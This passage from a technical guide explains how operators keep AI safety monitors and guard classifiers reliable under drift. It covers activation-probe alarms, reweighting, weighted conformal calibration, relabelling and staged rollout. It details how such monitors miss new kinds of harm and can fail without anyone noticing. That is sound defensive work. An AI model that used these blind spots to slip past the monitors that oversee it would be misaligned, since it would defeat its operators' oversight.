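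Sandoval and Topcu use the guard model's own activations instead. They train one probe to estimate the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong and another to do the same for "unsafe" verdicts, so the operator can track likely misses and likely false alarms separately. If the probes are calibrated for current traffic, the average estimate for "safe" verdicts equals the share of them that are misses. Drift can break that calibration, so they use a rise in the estimates as an alarm.

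They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding items from ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on, one category at a time. The share of added items rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The detector raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category had arrived. This is a better signal of misses than the number of blocks, but the alarm still came only after the new harm had become common.

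### Correcting for a changed base rate

A drift alarm doesn't show what kind of shift caused it, and the right correction depends on that. If the base rate has changed but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, the operator can reweight old labelled data:

weight of a harmful item = new π / old π

weight of a harmless item = (1 − new π) / (1 − old π)

In the invented example from the first section, where harmful scripts rose from 1% to 10% of the total, each old harmful script gets a weight of 10 and each old harmless one a weight of 0.91. Applying these weights to the old counts gives the new precision of 82% without any new labels. The operator can also use the reweighted data to choose a new threshold.

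This requires the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the classifier's outputs. For a monitor with two labels, their method amounts to solving the formula for the share flagged:

new π = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the invented example, the monitor now flags 9.8% of scripts, so the estimate is (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 10%. This method still works if the classifier is biased or poorly calibrated, as long as d and f are different and neither has changed.

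That last condition is a serious limitation when harm is rare. Suppose the base rate stays at 1 in 10,000 but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. The formula attributes the extra flags to harm and gives a base rate of 0.13%, 13 times the true value. An operator should review a sample of flags before concluding that harm has increased.

*Available Guardrails* measured the effects of reweighting on a classifier that labels users' requests, can decline to answer, and has a precision target of 90%. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

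A threshold that only caps the false-alarm rate needs no correction for this kind of shift, because it depends on the scores of harmless items, which have not changed.

### Correcting for changed inputs

If the inputs have changed but the same item would still get the same label, the operator can use weighted conformal calibration. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers it together with the version for a changed base rate. Ordinary conformal calibration counts every score in the calibration set equally. The weighted method gives each item a weight w equal to how common such items are in the new traffic divided by how common they were in the old. For a cap a on false alarms, the threshold is the lowest score t for which

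(total weight of calibration items scoring at most t) / (total weight of all calibration items + weight of the new item) ≥ 1 − a

Suppose the calibration set has 1,900 harmless Python scripts and 100 harmless Rust scripts, and Rust grows from 5% to 50% of harmless traffic. Each Python script gets a weight of 0.53 and each Rust script a weight of 10. The total weight is still 2,000, but half of it now comes from the 100 Rust scripts.

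*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting makes results more variable because it reduces the sample's effective size. A common estimate of that size is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is about 380 here instead of 2,000. One Rust script carries 0.5% of the total weight, so a cap of 1% depends on very few scripts. A cap of 0.1% would be impossible for a new Rust script, because its own weight is more than 0.1% of the total. If the calibration set contained no Rust at all, no weights could correct for the change.

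In this example, the weights come from counting the items in two languages. For most changes, the operator has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones and using its odds as the weights. Leong found that this failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Their activations contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so logistic regression could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It assigned every old prompt a very low probability of appearing in the new traffic, and every weight fell to Leong's minimum of 0.1. Because equal weights correct nothing, the result was almost the same as with ordinary calibration.

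The effective sample size didn't reveal the failure because equal weights give the highest possible value, here about 300 out of 300. A better check is to count how many weights are at the minimum and to test the old-versus-new classifier on prompts it was not trained on. When Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into "old" and "new", logistic regression was right on 94% of its training data, but its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53, close to chance.

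Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights fixed the collapse on the one kind of shift where Leong measured the result. The method was meant to include the correct label in its answer for 90% of prompts. This share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again.

These improvements are weaker evidence than they seem. The method can answer with both labels, which is always correct but gives the operator no information, and Leong didn't measure how often this happened. The effective sample size for Llama Guard was also only about 20. The experiment also violated the method's main assumption, that only the inputs change, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

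When harm is rare, an operator who wants to cap false alarms can usually skip estimating weights and calibrate directly on a random sample of recent items, after a quick review to remove any obvious harm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 items would contain only 0.3 harmful ones on average. Recalibrating this way restores the false-alarm rate, but fixing a ranking failure requires retraining.

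### Relabelling after a change in meaning

When only the policy changes, the weights that correct for changed inputs all equal 1, so reweighting has no effect. The operator needs fresh labels under the new policy, ideally concentrated on the items the changed rule affects. For example, if agents may now install packages only from an approved list, reviewers should relabel past installations first.

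A monitor with a written policy needs fresh labels too, because its error rates after an edit to the policy are unknown.

*Available Guardrails* simulated this kind of shift by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. Recalibrating on fresh labels can make a classifier decline more often, but it can't teach the classifier the new rule. At a severity of 5%, recalibration raised precision to 91.3%, but the classifier answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold could be shown to meet the target, so the classifier answered none.

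Such a shift is also slow to detect. In the same experiments, a drift detector that obtained labels for 5% of traffic found a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. An operator who changes the policy knows when it changed, and so should relabel immediately instead of waiting for an alarm.

The number of fresh labels needed depends mostly on how close the monitor is to its target. Suppose the target is that at most 10% of a monitor's accepted decisions are wrong, and an operator wants to show this with 95% confidence. If the true share is 5%, *Available Guardrails* calculates that 179 labelled decisions give an 80% chance of success. Showing this for 50 groups at once takes 450 labels per group if the true share is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%. When a monitor barely meets its target, improving it may take less work than collecting enough labels to show that it meets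 the target.

### Releasing a retrained monitor

A retrained monitor may detect the new harm and still be worse overall. Before it makes any decisions, the operator should take it through several checks:

1. Write down the required detection rate and the permitted false-alarm rate before looking at any results.
2. Set a new threshold on fresh calibration data, because the old threshold belongs to the old monitor's scores.
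3. Run every old test set as well as new held-out examples.
4. Run the new monitor silently on live traffic while the old one continues to make the decisions.
5. Release it to a small share of users, with a tested way to switch back.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for learned systems that control equipment, in which the operator tests monitoring and rollback before full release.

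The old test sets show whether retraining on new harm has reduced detection of familiar harm. Sandoval and Topcu include this check in their automatic repairs, accepting an updated set of probes only if the fall in detection and the rise in false alarms since before the drift are each within a fixed tolerance. A test for either error rate alone could have accepted updates that merely moved the threshold. Of 100 simulated drift episodes, 79 ended in a repair that passed both tests within the labelling budget, and 87 did when labelling was limited only by the amount of available data. The others would have required fine-tuning the guard model itself.

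In a silent trial, the old and new monitors score the same items, so reviewers can learn most from the items on which the monitors disagree. Suppose that in one day the old monitor flags 4,083 items, the new one flags 3,000, and 2,500 of these are flagged by both. Reviewers then need to read the 1,583 items that only the old monitor flagged and the 500 that only the new one flagged. If the first group contains 5 harmful items and the second 12, the new monitor caught 7 more harmful items and raised 1,090 fewer false alarms. Reviewers don't need to find the harmful items that both monitors missed, because those don't change the difference between the monitors.

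One day of data is not enough to establish that detection improved. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. Over a week at the same rates, the split would be 84 to 35, which would be very unlikely by chance. Even then, the absolute miss rate would be unknown.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a silent trial of a system that checks an AI agent's reports for errors disguised as plausible text. The system uses fixed rules followed by a language model, but the procedure also applies to trained classifiers. The first live run revealed a recurring false alarm, which Wu fixed before it could affect anyone. The system produced no false alarms over a further 26 days and met the criteria Wu had set before looking at the data.

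After release, the system flagged nothing for 12 days. Wu reported its precision as undefined instead of counting the lack of flags as a success. A lack of flags can mean that there was nothing to find, that the system missed everything, or that it wasn't working. The system had already stopped working unnoticed during development, when a version that was supposed to act on its findings did nothing and gave no error. An operator can rule out this kind of failure by regularly sending a known harmful example through the complete system and checking that it triggers a flag.

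Wu's offline tests also show why old test sets are not enough. The rules detected all six known failures but none of four new ones. These are tiny samples from one author's own system, but the same pattern could appear in any monitor whose developers add each discovered failure to its training data.

A silent trial of a coding-agent monitor also can't show whether the agent would find a safe alternative, repeat the action or give up after a block, because a silent monitor never blocks anything. The operator can measure this only in the limited release, by comparing complete sessions under the old and new monitors. Any drift detector also needs a new reference set at that point, because the retrained monitor will score the same traffic differently.
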